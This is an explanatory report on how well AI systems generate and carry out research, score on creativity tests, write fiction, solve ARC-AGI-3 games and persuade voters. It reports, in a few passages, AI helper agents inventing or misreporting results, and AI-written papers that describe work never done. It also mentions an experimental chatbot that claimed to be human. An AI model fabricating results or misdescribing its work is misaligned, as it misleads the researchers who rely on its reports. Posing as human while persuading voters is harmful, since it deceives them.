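In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how good the ideas were by having researchers carry them out. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each one a proposal from the earlier study, without revealing whether it came from AI (24 proposals) or a person (19). The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the central method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers, also without knowing where the ideas had come from.

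| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas finished ahead on every measure, but with only 43 projects, that lead could be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that AI's apparent advantage disappeared, but not that the human ideas were better.

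Poor work by the people who carried out the AI ideas doesn't seem to explain the fall. Reviewers judged that both sets of projects followed the original proposals about equally closely and had equally good code.

Luck may partly explain why the AI ideas' scores fell further than the human ideas' scores. The 24 AI proposals had scored 6.0 for expected effectiveness, above the average of about 5.5 for AI proposals in the full study. The 19 human proposals had scored 4.8, below their group's average of 5.1. When scores are noisy, unusually high or low ones tend to move back towards the average on a second measurement. But even if both deviations were pure luck, they would account for only about 0.8 of the 1.8 points by which the AI ideas fell further, so most of the gap is probably real.

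An idea can look better than it turns out to be because reviewers can judge its novelty from a proposal but can't know whether the method works until someone tests it. According to a summary of the project in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), reviewers of finished projects always consider the experimental results and apply a higher standard of rigour, whereas reviewers of proposals often have to speculate.

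The way the agent chose its proposals may have made this worse. It ranked them with a model that Si and colleagues had selected because it was good at predicting which papers a conference had accepted. Choosing the few most promising-looking ideas from a large set favours those that look better than they are. Among the AI ideas, the ones that reviewers had found most exciting as proposals even tended to be less exciting once carried out.

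A better filter for research ideas may be possible. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes* (2025) describes a system that reads two ideas and predicts which will do better in experiments. On 35 ideas that researchers had carried out for Si and colleagues but not yet published, the system was right 63.6% of the time. The sample is small and the improvement on guessing is modest, but even that could help an agent that generates thousands of ideas.

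### Two research questions and two rejections

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and it only had to write proposals. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave newer agents whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Developers had previously tested such agents by submitting their papers to conferences, but reviewing is inconsistent. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that were accepted.

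Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the findings. An author of each paper, who had spent months on the same question, graded the agent's answer. One question was about the personas, or characters, that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other, from a paper on models that make predictions from tables, was how to build a detector that warns when the data given to a model no longer resemble the data it was built for.

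Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing credit and full web access. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. The agents' success with the engineering surprised the research team. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

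The authors rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. David Africa of AISI, who graded the personas paper, called its experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agent had tested a few traits that it seemed to have picked by hand. In the tables paper, the agent had tried a few of the model's internal signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both graders also found the writing nearly impossible to follow.

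The agents had enough ideas at the start, and both graders thought these first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. Each agent began with its most ambitious hypothesis, so it ended up with its weakest. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never tried another, although it had more than 100 hours left. Both finished with over half of their $3,000 unspent.

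Both also had access to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, including that the examples were hand-picked. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. A good researcher might have started again, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims until the papers were honest but contained little of substance.

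Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it, but they point out that a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right both times. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* describes stronger evidence from Harvard, where 134 reviews of draft papers by well-paid academics were compared with reviews by Anthropic's Claude Opus. Three former journal editors read ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time, presumably in 26 of 30 verdicts. Ten pairs is a small sample, but the result is consistent with agents that could get good criticism but could not act on it.

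The collaborators disagree about the cause of the failure. Some blame a lack of creativity, and others blame poor judgement or an inability to let go of a first conclusion. Recovering from a failed approach is also part of execution, and these agents recovered easily from crashed machines but not when they needed to replace their plan. The result is therefore not clearly a failure of either execution or insight.

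Two papers are a very small sample, and some of the conditions were harsh on the agents. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to hand in a paper and could not report failure instead. The original authors had spent far more time and computing on their work. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their leading members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

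A second run on the question about tables, using GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, also made no new contribution. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake from the first, spending the $3,000 in just over two days. It did find and use a real dataset, whereas the first agent had relied mainly on artificial ones. The team could not test Claude Fable 5, the strongest model of the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research.

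The agents at least reported their failures honestly. Their helpers invented or misreported results five times, but the lead agent was told to check their work and caught every case. Agents in a larger test did much worse. According to Inc. Russia, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open problems from specialists at American national laboratories, in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the specialists' conditions, and about 114 failed a check on scientific integrity, most often because they described work that the system had not done. GPT-6 Astra had the best record, with 11 of its 15 papers passing the integrity check, but it also judged the papers. The specialists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time.

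### Designing the experiment

AI does much better when somebody else sets the question and each attempt returns a score. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents outperformed a human baseline under these conditions, including one by Wen and colleagues (2026). There, agents working in parallel looked for better ways to train a strong model using supervision from a weaker one. The comparison with people was limited. An automatic test scored the agents' attempts, so they could always track their progress.

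Such results could reflect fast programming more than good choices. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, separates the two. The model under test decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a fixed coding agent does all the programming. Sherburn calls the ability being tested experimental research taste, and measures it by how much computing a researcher needs:

multiplier = computing the expert used to reach a score / computing the model used to reach the same score

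Twenty-four experts attempted eight unpublished AI research problems, with at least two experts on each, and the best attempt at each problem served as the human baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, meaning it needed about 43% as much computing as the expert. The interval for the multiplier runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's lead could be slight or very large. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt.

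The multiplier for the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Progress measured by the final score has not sped up, and its doubling time is 14.6 months. The models are quickly learning to reach a given result with fewer experiments, but the best result they can reach is improving much more slowly.

AI has also become good at designing studies in political science, where no score is available. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Doctoral students and AI graders compared each proposal with a condensed version of a paper by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist, without knowing which was which. GPT-4's designs won 9% of the time. Nearly all the leading models released since January 2026 did better than Snyder, mainly because they had learned to look for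 natural experiments, situations where chance or an arbitrary rule has split people into comparable groups.

The comparison favours the models in two ways. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and standards for this kind of evidence have probably risen since. His designs also had to use records that existed, while a proposal can assume the right data exist. Nobody has carried out the AI designs, so some may disappoint in the same way as the ideas Si and colleagues tested.

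### Choosing the question

Hall and Myers also asked which proposal would teach us more about something important if it worked. On this question, even the newest models' proposals mostly lost to Snyder's, although the models had been given summaries of 22 of his papers as examples of good taste.

Yet the human graders showed no consistent agreement about which questions were better, and Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a question in political science is a meaningful idea. Snyder can still win clearly on average when graders agree this little. If two graders each preferred Snyder's question in 65% of pairs, and their choices were otherwise unrelated, they would agree in 0.65² + 0.35², or 54.5%, of pairs, which is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance. But a preference this weak gives a developer little to train on, and it may partly reflect a liking for the kind of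 question the field already asks.

Experts in AI safety have similar trouble agreeing. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Before the researchers discussed the proposals, their preferences matched only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they talked in pairs and only the most confident judgements were counted. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals with a clear difference in score. They estimate that another researcher would agree with these preferences 77% of the time.

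The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60% of those pairs, and almost no model did clearly better than guessing. The margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the test can't rank the models, but it does show that they did worse than the researchers. Unlike the models, the researchers had the advantage of talking to a colleague before settling on a score. Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, the models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each one answered it.

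Another way to measure taste is to test whether a model can anticipate what researchers will choose to do next. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature of four research areas as it stood in 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with papers the same research communities published in 2026. The models reached about 26% of the human level at citing the same literature as those papers and 18% at matching their ideas.

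Matching human papers is a questionable standard because it favors fashionable ideas over original ones. To check for this, Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals and papers without knowing their origin. The AI ideas that no human paper shared received the worst reviews, so they were probably weak ideas, not overlooked opportunities. Reviewers thought the AI proposals fell furthest short in their chances of success and least short in presentation.

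Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models can find the directions a field is moving in but struggle to turn them into concrete approaches. Hall and Myers found nearly the opposite, that the models' designs were good but their questions were weaker. The two fields may differ in what an approach requires. A political scientist can apply a standard method, such as a natural experiment, to a new case, whereas an AI researcher often needs a new method that works in practice. Zhong and colleagues' finding resembles the result on the two NeurIPS questions, where the agents began in sensible directions but made no progress.

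Agents that choose their own studies also tend to stay close to existing work. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes an experiment in which 936 agents worked for 12 weeks in laboratories run by people. The people set broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses, designed the studies and published 936 papers. In a blind comparison with recent human papers, the agents' work scored higher for rigour and clarity and lower for novelty and significance. Only 20% of the agents' papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers.

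At least some of these ratings came from language models that read only the text. That is a reason for caution, because in the same experiment text-only reviews missed faults that appeared when somebody ran the code. Even so, the difference between 20% and 89% is very large. Without direction, the agents tended to choose small models and minor variations on existing tests, which take few resources to study and are easy to finish.

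### Credit for a discovery

A real discovery would be better evidence than any of these ratings, but it can be hard to tell who made it. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported that a research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

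If the group's account is right, people had already recognised that the subject was worth studying, and Claude did not find it by itself. Claude may still have contributed an important step, as OpenAI's agents probably did with the Navier–Stokes equations. Finding out would require comparing what the group had shared with what Claude added. A scientist who gives a chatbot unpublished results for help with the analysis may also have to worry about who gets the credit.

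### What people still do in the laboratories

AI companies have the most experience of using AI for research, but their published figures are self-reported. Anthropic says that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also said that people had intervened in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and that "people still set our research priorities".

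Both companies have an interest in appearing to be ahead, so an outside estimate is useful. METR, which had unusually deep access to Anthropic for an investigation in autumn 2026, estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this amounts to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, and they now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check all of METR's reasoning.

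Naam disputes such forecasts, arguing that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) likewise concludes that it cannot, based on early evidence from a new Epoch AI test.

The pace of research could double even if agents can't yet do the research alone. A team with more ideas than time to test them will move much faster if agents run ten experiments in the time one used to take, even if people think of all ten. METR's estimate is therefore weak evidence about whether AI has good ideas of its own, but it does suggest that a company can get a great deal of research out of agents while its staff still choose the questions. How long that lasts depends partly on whether choosing good questions becomes the slowest step, as deciding what to build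 may already be in software.

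## Creativity tests, fiction and unfamiliar puzzles

Finding out whether a research idea was any good can take months, but psychologists have tests of creativity that take a few minutes and need no specialist knowledge. Many of them measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different answers to an open-ended problem. One asks for unusual uses of an everyday object, such as a brick. Building a house would score low, and holding down papers would score higher. According to *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026), scoring usually depends on human raters, and studies that compare people with AI on these tests contradict one another, probably because their methods differ.

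### Naming unrelated words

The Divergent Association Task is easier to score. Test-takers list ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A program represents each word as a list of numbers, based on which other words often appear near it in a large body of text. It then calculates how similar each pair is, with 1 for words used in the same way and about 0 for unrelated words.

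score = 100 × (1 − average similarity of all pairs)

"Shoes" and "soccer" often occur in the same texts, so they lower the score more than "rosemary" and "prickle" do. An average similarity of 0.2 gives a score of 80, which is close to the human average.

Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared 100,000 people with models released up to June 2025, collecting 500 lists from each model. Several models beat the average person, but none matched the average score of the more creative half of the people. If scores follow a bell curve, that average is at about the 79th percentile, so a model could fall short of it and still outscore most people. GPT-4 scored 85.6 at its most random setting, higher than 72% of people.

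An earlier study, Chen and Ding's *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (2023), ranked GPT-4 above 96% of people. But the study had the model always pick its most likely next word, which produces much the same list every time, so the result is weak evidence of how it typically answers.

Newer models are not clearly better. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 26,585 people, who averaged 80.9. Its regression implies an average of about 83.5 for Kimi 2.6, a Chinese model, which would put it near the 65th percentile, 78.8 for the two Claude models, and 76.8 for the five OpenAI models, one of which was the old GPT-3.5. Larger models did better up to a point, beyond which extra size helped little or not at all, though the researchers had to guess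 the size of the commercial models.

In people, divergent thinking has some connection with real creative achievement, according to research cited by Zhuo and colleagues. The evidence that these scores predict creative work is much weaker for models. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) found in *Beyond Divergent Creativity* that leading models scored below two baselines with no creative ability. Such baselines can score well because words drawn at random from a dictionary are usually unrelated. When the test also required the words to suit a given context, smaller models often scored as the most creative, while more advanced ones gave words that were more fitting but less novel.

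Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 both at naming unrelated words and at writing stories, poems and film synopses. But they scored the writing mainly with another measure of distance between words, so some agreement between the two results was likely. They also cite a study in which AI stories passed a test of creative writing three to ten times less often than stories by professionals. A high score on the word task is therefore poor evidence that a model can write a good story.

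### The same answer many times

Averages also don't show how often the same words recur across lists. In Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' study, more than 90% of the lists from GPT-4-turbo, a later version of GPT-4, contained the word "ocean". The most common word in people's lists, "car", appeared in 1.4% of them.

The repetition extends to ordinary requests. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were. For 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity between the model's own answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports the same general pattern in 13 languages.

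Any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so a similarity of 0.8 is weaker evidence of repeated ideas than it looks. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20% to 32% of answers with different ideas also exceeded this threshold. The pairs in the original study exceeded it two or three times as often, so some of the effect remains. But Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and their best-known example, a metaphor about time, was one of the least varied of 12 topics. Still, when Schaeffer and colleagues gave that request to 15 newer models, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. Changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied.

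Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, supply the missing human baseline. They asked native and non-native speakers of English to write metaphors without AI, with ideas from AI, or with AI only polishing the explanation of a metaphor they had thought of themselves. Independent raters scored individual metaphors higher when AI had supplied the ideas, but the metaphors as a group were about 7% less varied. Polishing had almost no effect on variety.

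The researchers then had three models write metaphors in the role of each participant, using details such as age, education and first language. Every AI collection was less varied than every human one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with 75.3% of the variety of people working without AI. Making the models choose words more randomly helped only up to a point. At the highest setting, GPT-4o mini's metaphors became more varied largely because they became less coherent, with about one word in seven being gibberish. The study is a preprint about one kind of writing, and better prompts might increase variety more than the participant details did.

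AI answers can be better than people's individually but worse as a set. For example, suppose 100 people each suggest a use for a brick, an AI model answers the same question 100 times, and judges score every answer out of 10.

| | Answers | Different ideas | Scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 5 | all 7 | 7 |
| People | 100 | 50, each suggested twice | 10 ideas score 9, 20 score 5 and 20 score 3 | 5 |

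Every AI answer beats 80% of the human answers, so someone who wants a single idea is better off asking the AI. But the people produced ten times as many ideas, and ten of those are better than any of the AI's. Asking people is therefore better for someone who has time to read all 100 answers and can recognise a good idea, which even experts found hard with research proposals. Asking the AI another 100 times would mostly produce the same five ideas.

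### Fiction, judged blind

Fiction is a more demanding test because the judges read finished work. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers and three AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own passages.

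At first the models had only instructions and some examples of the author's style. The trained writers preferred the human passages in 82.7% of comparisons, according to a companion paper, Chakrabarty and Dhillon's *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026). General readers slightly preferred the quality of the AI's writing, choosing it in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model. The general readers hardly agreed with one another, while the trained writers agreed moderately well. The companion paper's analysis of the judges' reasons helps explain the split. General readers mostly looked for clarity and flow, while the writers paid more attention to narrative voice, imagery and the inner lives of characters.

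The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of 30 of the authors. The trained writers reversed their verdict, now choosing the AI passage 58% of the time for quality and 74% of the time for faithfulness to the author's style. General readers chose it 70% of the time for quality and 80% for style. On quality, the AI came out ahead for 28 of the 30 authors.

Training on a single author removed many of the habits that make AI prose recognizable, especially clichés. A detection program had identified 97% of the earlier AI passages but flagged only 3% of the new ones. The flat style of a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to what the underlying model can write. Much of the sameness may also come from how companies train chatbots, which is to give answers that most people find acceptable, such as the safe metaphor of time as a river.

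However, the experiment tested imitation more than invention. The instructions specified each passage's content in detail, and the voice came from an author who had spent a career developing it. The human writers also had to write in someone else's voice, which they had not trained to do. A 450-word passage can't show whether a model can sustain a plot, and Chakrabarty and colleagues say that the models of the time could not do this over thousands of words without human help. Those models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

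The low price could matter to publishers even if the prose is only as good as a professional's. Training a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, about 0.3% of what the writers in the study would charge for a manuscript of that length. The $81 excludes the work of turning the raw text into a novel, which would probably be most of the total cost.

### Games without instructions

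Unlike fiction and word lists, puzzles with a hidden rule have a correct answer, and until recently AI was very bad at unfamiliar ones. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests general reasoning, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of simple games on a grid of coloured squares, with no instructions and no stated goal. The player has a few buttons and can sometimes click on a square. Pressing a button might move a block or rotate a shape, and the player has to work out from such effects how the game works and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later ones combine rules from earlier ones.

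The scoring, which *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets out, rewards learning from few moves:

level score = (moves a typical person needed / moves the AI needed)²

An AI system that takes 20 moves where a person took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight, and credit for beating people is capped. The best model in March, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A player who matched people on the first level of one in every 13 games and solved nothing else would score about the same.

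The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the estimate uses the official records of play.

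By September the best AI score had risen greatly, though the size of the increase depends on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results on 55 private games.

| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

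TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 99.9% score was widely shared alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. But that 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with 62.7%.

### Where the ability lies

The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. In the Standard harness, Astra can carry forward notes that it writes, but loses its private reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter preserves the reasoning and condenses the record when it becomes too long. Neither feature contains any information about the games.

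OpenAI had already raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by keeping the model's reasoning and summarising its history. The harness ARC Prize used at the time discarded the reasoning after every move and eventually dropped the oldest moves as well.

Most of the ability to discover the rules must therefore lie in the model itself, since Astra couldn't work out how a game works from better memory alone. In the Standard harness, it lacks a reliable way to retain what it has learned. The Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human testers could remember their own thoughts. ARC Prize still believes that a truly general AI should succeed with the Standard harness. That is also reasonable, since deciding what to write down is part of solving a long problem, and a common interface makes it easier to compare models from different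 companies.

Other harnesses contain much more human help. In one of the foundation's early tests, a harness that researchers had developed on a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but left it at 0% on another. Much of the ability in the first game evidently came from the strategy people had built in. Strands Agents, a maker of agent software, claims a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. Astra passed an independent check on private games, but the Strands harness has not had one, so it is impossible to tell how much of its gain would carry over to games its designers had never seen.

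Training could also have helped Astra by giving it practice on similar games. The foundation suspects that companies' models had already practised on puzzles like those in its two earlier tests, because Gemini 3 used the tests' colour code although nobody had mentioned it. Keeping games private stops models from memorising the answers, but not from practising on thousands of similar games, and OpenAI's results can't rule out such practice.

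With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even after it learned to finish the games. Astra also invented a shorthand to record the positions of objects and plan its moves. It cost much more than the human testers, at about $340 a game in its best run, while the testers earned about $13 for each game they tried and $5 for each one they finished.

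This is strong evidence against the claim that AI can't find hidden rules in unfamiliar settings. But in these games the same move always has the same effect, and every game has a goal that its designer chose and a clear signal when the player reaches it. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, where no designer has decided in advance what counts as winning.

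## Whether laboratory persuasion reaches elections and campaigns

Nobody can see which speech, advertisement or conversation produced an election result, so it is hard to tell whether AI's success in persuasion experiments carries over to politics. Researchers also paid participants in the experiments for their attention, whereas a campaign has to attract voters' attention and then keep any support it gains until polling day.

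### One million voters

The number of minds a campaign changes is a product of four factors:

lasting change = people targeted × share who engage × effect per conversation × share of the effect retained

A campaign's reach depends on how many voters it contacts and what share of them talk to its chatbot. If it contacts one million voters and 2% talk to the chatbot, it has 20,000 conversations. In the contests with expert persuaders, AI moved attitudes by 12.9 points at first and 1.9 points some months later. If these conversations had the same effect, the average shift across all one million voters would be 0.26 points at first and 0.04 points later.

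Points on an attitude scale don't convert into a number of supporters. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) is a better source for that because it measured how many people supported a policy on college tuition for illegal immigrants. A conversation with a chatbot raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. The last column below assumes that 15% of the initial effect remains after several months, as in the contests with experts.

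| Share who engage | Conversations | New supporters at once | After five weeks | After several months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2,000 | 260 | 100 | 39 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,300 | 500 | 195 |
| 2% | 20,000 | 2,600 | 1,000 | 390 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 13,000 | 5,000 | 1,950 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 65,000 | 25,000 | 9,750 |

Doubling any factor doubles the result, so the factor that varies most in practice matters most. Replacing the AI with elite debaters would reduce the effect per conversation by about a third. Waiting several months instead of five weeks would reduce the share of the effect retained from 38% to 15%. Engagement varies far more than either the effect per conversation or the share retained. A team of debaters that talked to 3.1% of voters would initially change as many minds as an AI that talked to 2%.

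The debaters would cost much more, though. Their 31,000 conversations, at 14 minutes each, would take over 7,000 hours and cost more than £200,000 at the experiment's rate of £30 an hour. Chen and colleagues paid about five cents per conversation to run their chatbot, or $1,000 for 20,000 conversations, although longer conversations with newer models would cost more. AI therefore affects how many conversations a campaign can afford more than what each one achieves.

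The table probably overstates the gains, because it assumes that voters who answer a campaign are as easy to persuade as paid participants. Chen and colleagues compared conversations with the two groups and found signs that the voters are harder to persuade. Some of the voters who answer will also be supporters already.

### Campaign texts in 2026

Campaigns have begun to use chatbots by text message, which gives some idea of how many voters engage with them in practice. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts texted voters it had identified as undecided and invited them to question a virtual assistant that supported the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. The group said it had texted more than 1.1 million people and over 10,000 had responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court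 Election* (2026). That is a response rate of about 0.9%. The conversations took place in less than three weeks (Deseret News, 2026).

At the effect sizes in the table, 10,000 conversations would have produced about 1,300 new supporters, of whom 500 would still have been in favour five weeks later. Taylor won by a wide margin, so even a much larger effect would not have changed the outcome. Wisconsin Public Radio's report does not include a figure for votes gained.

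The midterm elections in November brought more campaigns of this kind. In *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, Javaid (2026) reports that Convos, which supplied the Wisconsin software, worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and wanted to work with more than 100 in 2026. By July it had reached about half that target. Most of the available figures come from companies selling the service. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a rival of Convos, told Javaid that 5% to 10% of people respond to Vector's texts, that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more messages, and that some people talk to its agent for hours.

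Santalucia also said the company had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. The two claims are compatible if each person received several texts, or if many responses never became conversations. An engagement rate can therefore range from 1% to 10% depending on what a company counts, and companies usually advertise the higher number.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a lower figure, from a campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters responded. Of those who responded, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about 0.2% to 0.3% of all those targeted. Leaving aside Vector's estimate, an assumed 2% is therefore near the top of what the campaigns themselves have reported.

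These chatbots also differed from the ones in the experiments. A person usually writes the first text, and Convos advises campaigns to keep it to a sentence and a question. If the rest of the conversation is as brief, campaigns are using AI in the format where it only tied with coached debaters. According to Convos's co-founder, the Wisconsin assistant relied solely on material from Defend Our Courts. That restriction should reduce false claims, but it also leaves the assistant fewer facts to argue with. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns experimenting with the technology to hear from more voters, and only sometimes to persuade them.

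Low cost may make engagement worse. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland, told Javaid that she gets as many as five political texts a day and finds them very annoying. Jessica Alter, whose organisation helps Democrats with digital marketing, says that texting worked until campaigns overused it. If every campaign can afford to answer every voter, voters will receive even more texts and probably ignore a larger share of them.

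Disclosing the use of AI may hurt campaigns less than they fear. California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose in their first message when the sender is a virtual assistant. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, a chatbot that claimed to be human was no more persuasive than one that disclosed it was an AI. But everyone in that experiment had already agreed to take part, so it couldn't show whether disclosure stops people from replying.

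### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues also calculated that persuading one voter costs $100 with ordinary campaign advertising and $48 to $74 with a chatbot. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, gives the chatbot range in the published version as $48 to $75.

The researchers advertised the chatbot on Meta's social networks, then advertised it again with an offer of $1 for a conversation. They also recruited people from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay.

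| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed effect after about a month | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid volunteers from Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, volunteers from Meta paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific participants | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The assumed effects in the third column largely determine the result. In the experiments, a video of a person arguing for the policy was as persuasive as the chatbot, and 5 points of each effect remained after five weeks. But participants had to watch the video and were told to pay careful attention. Chen and colleagues therefore asked 12 academics and campaign professionals what share of the effect an ad would have in the real world. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The calculation uses the lowest answer,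 1%, for ads but does not reduce the effect for chatbots at all.

If the experts' median estimate is right, an ad would have an effect of 0.7 points and cost about $7 per persuaded voter, a small fraction of the chatbot's cost. The chatbot is cheaper only if ads keep less than about 2% of their laboratory effect while conversations keep all of it. Chen and colleagues had reasons for choosing such a low figure. Field experiments have often found that campaigns persuade hardly anyone, and experts tend to overrate persuasion. Someone typing replies is also paying more attention than someone waiting for an ad to finish. But most other things that weaken a real campaign, such as rival messages and the news, would also weaken the effect of a conversation.

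A "persuaded voter" here is someone who came to agree with a policy. The experiments did not measure votes, and a person can change their mind about college tuition and still vote for the same party.

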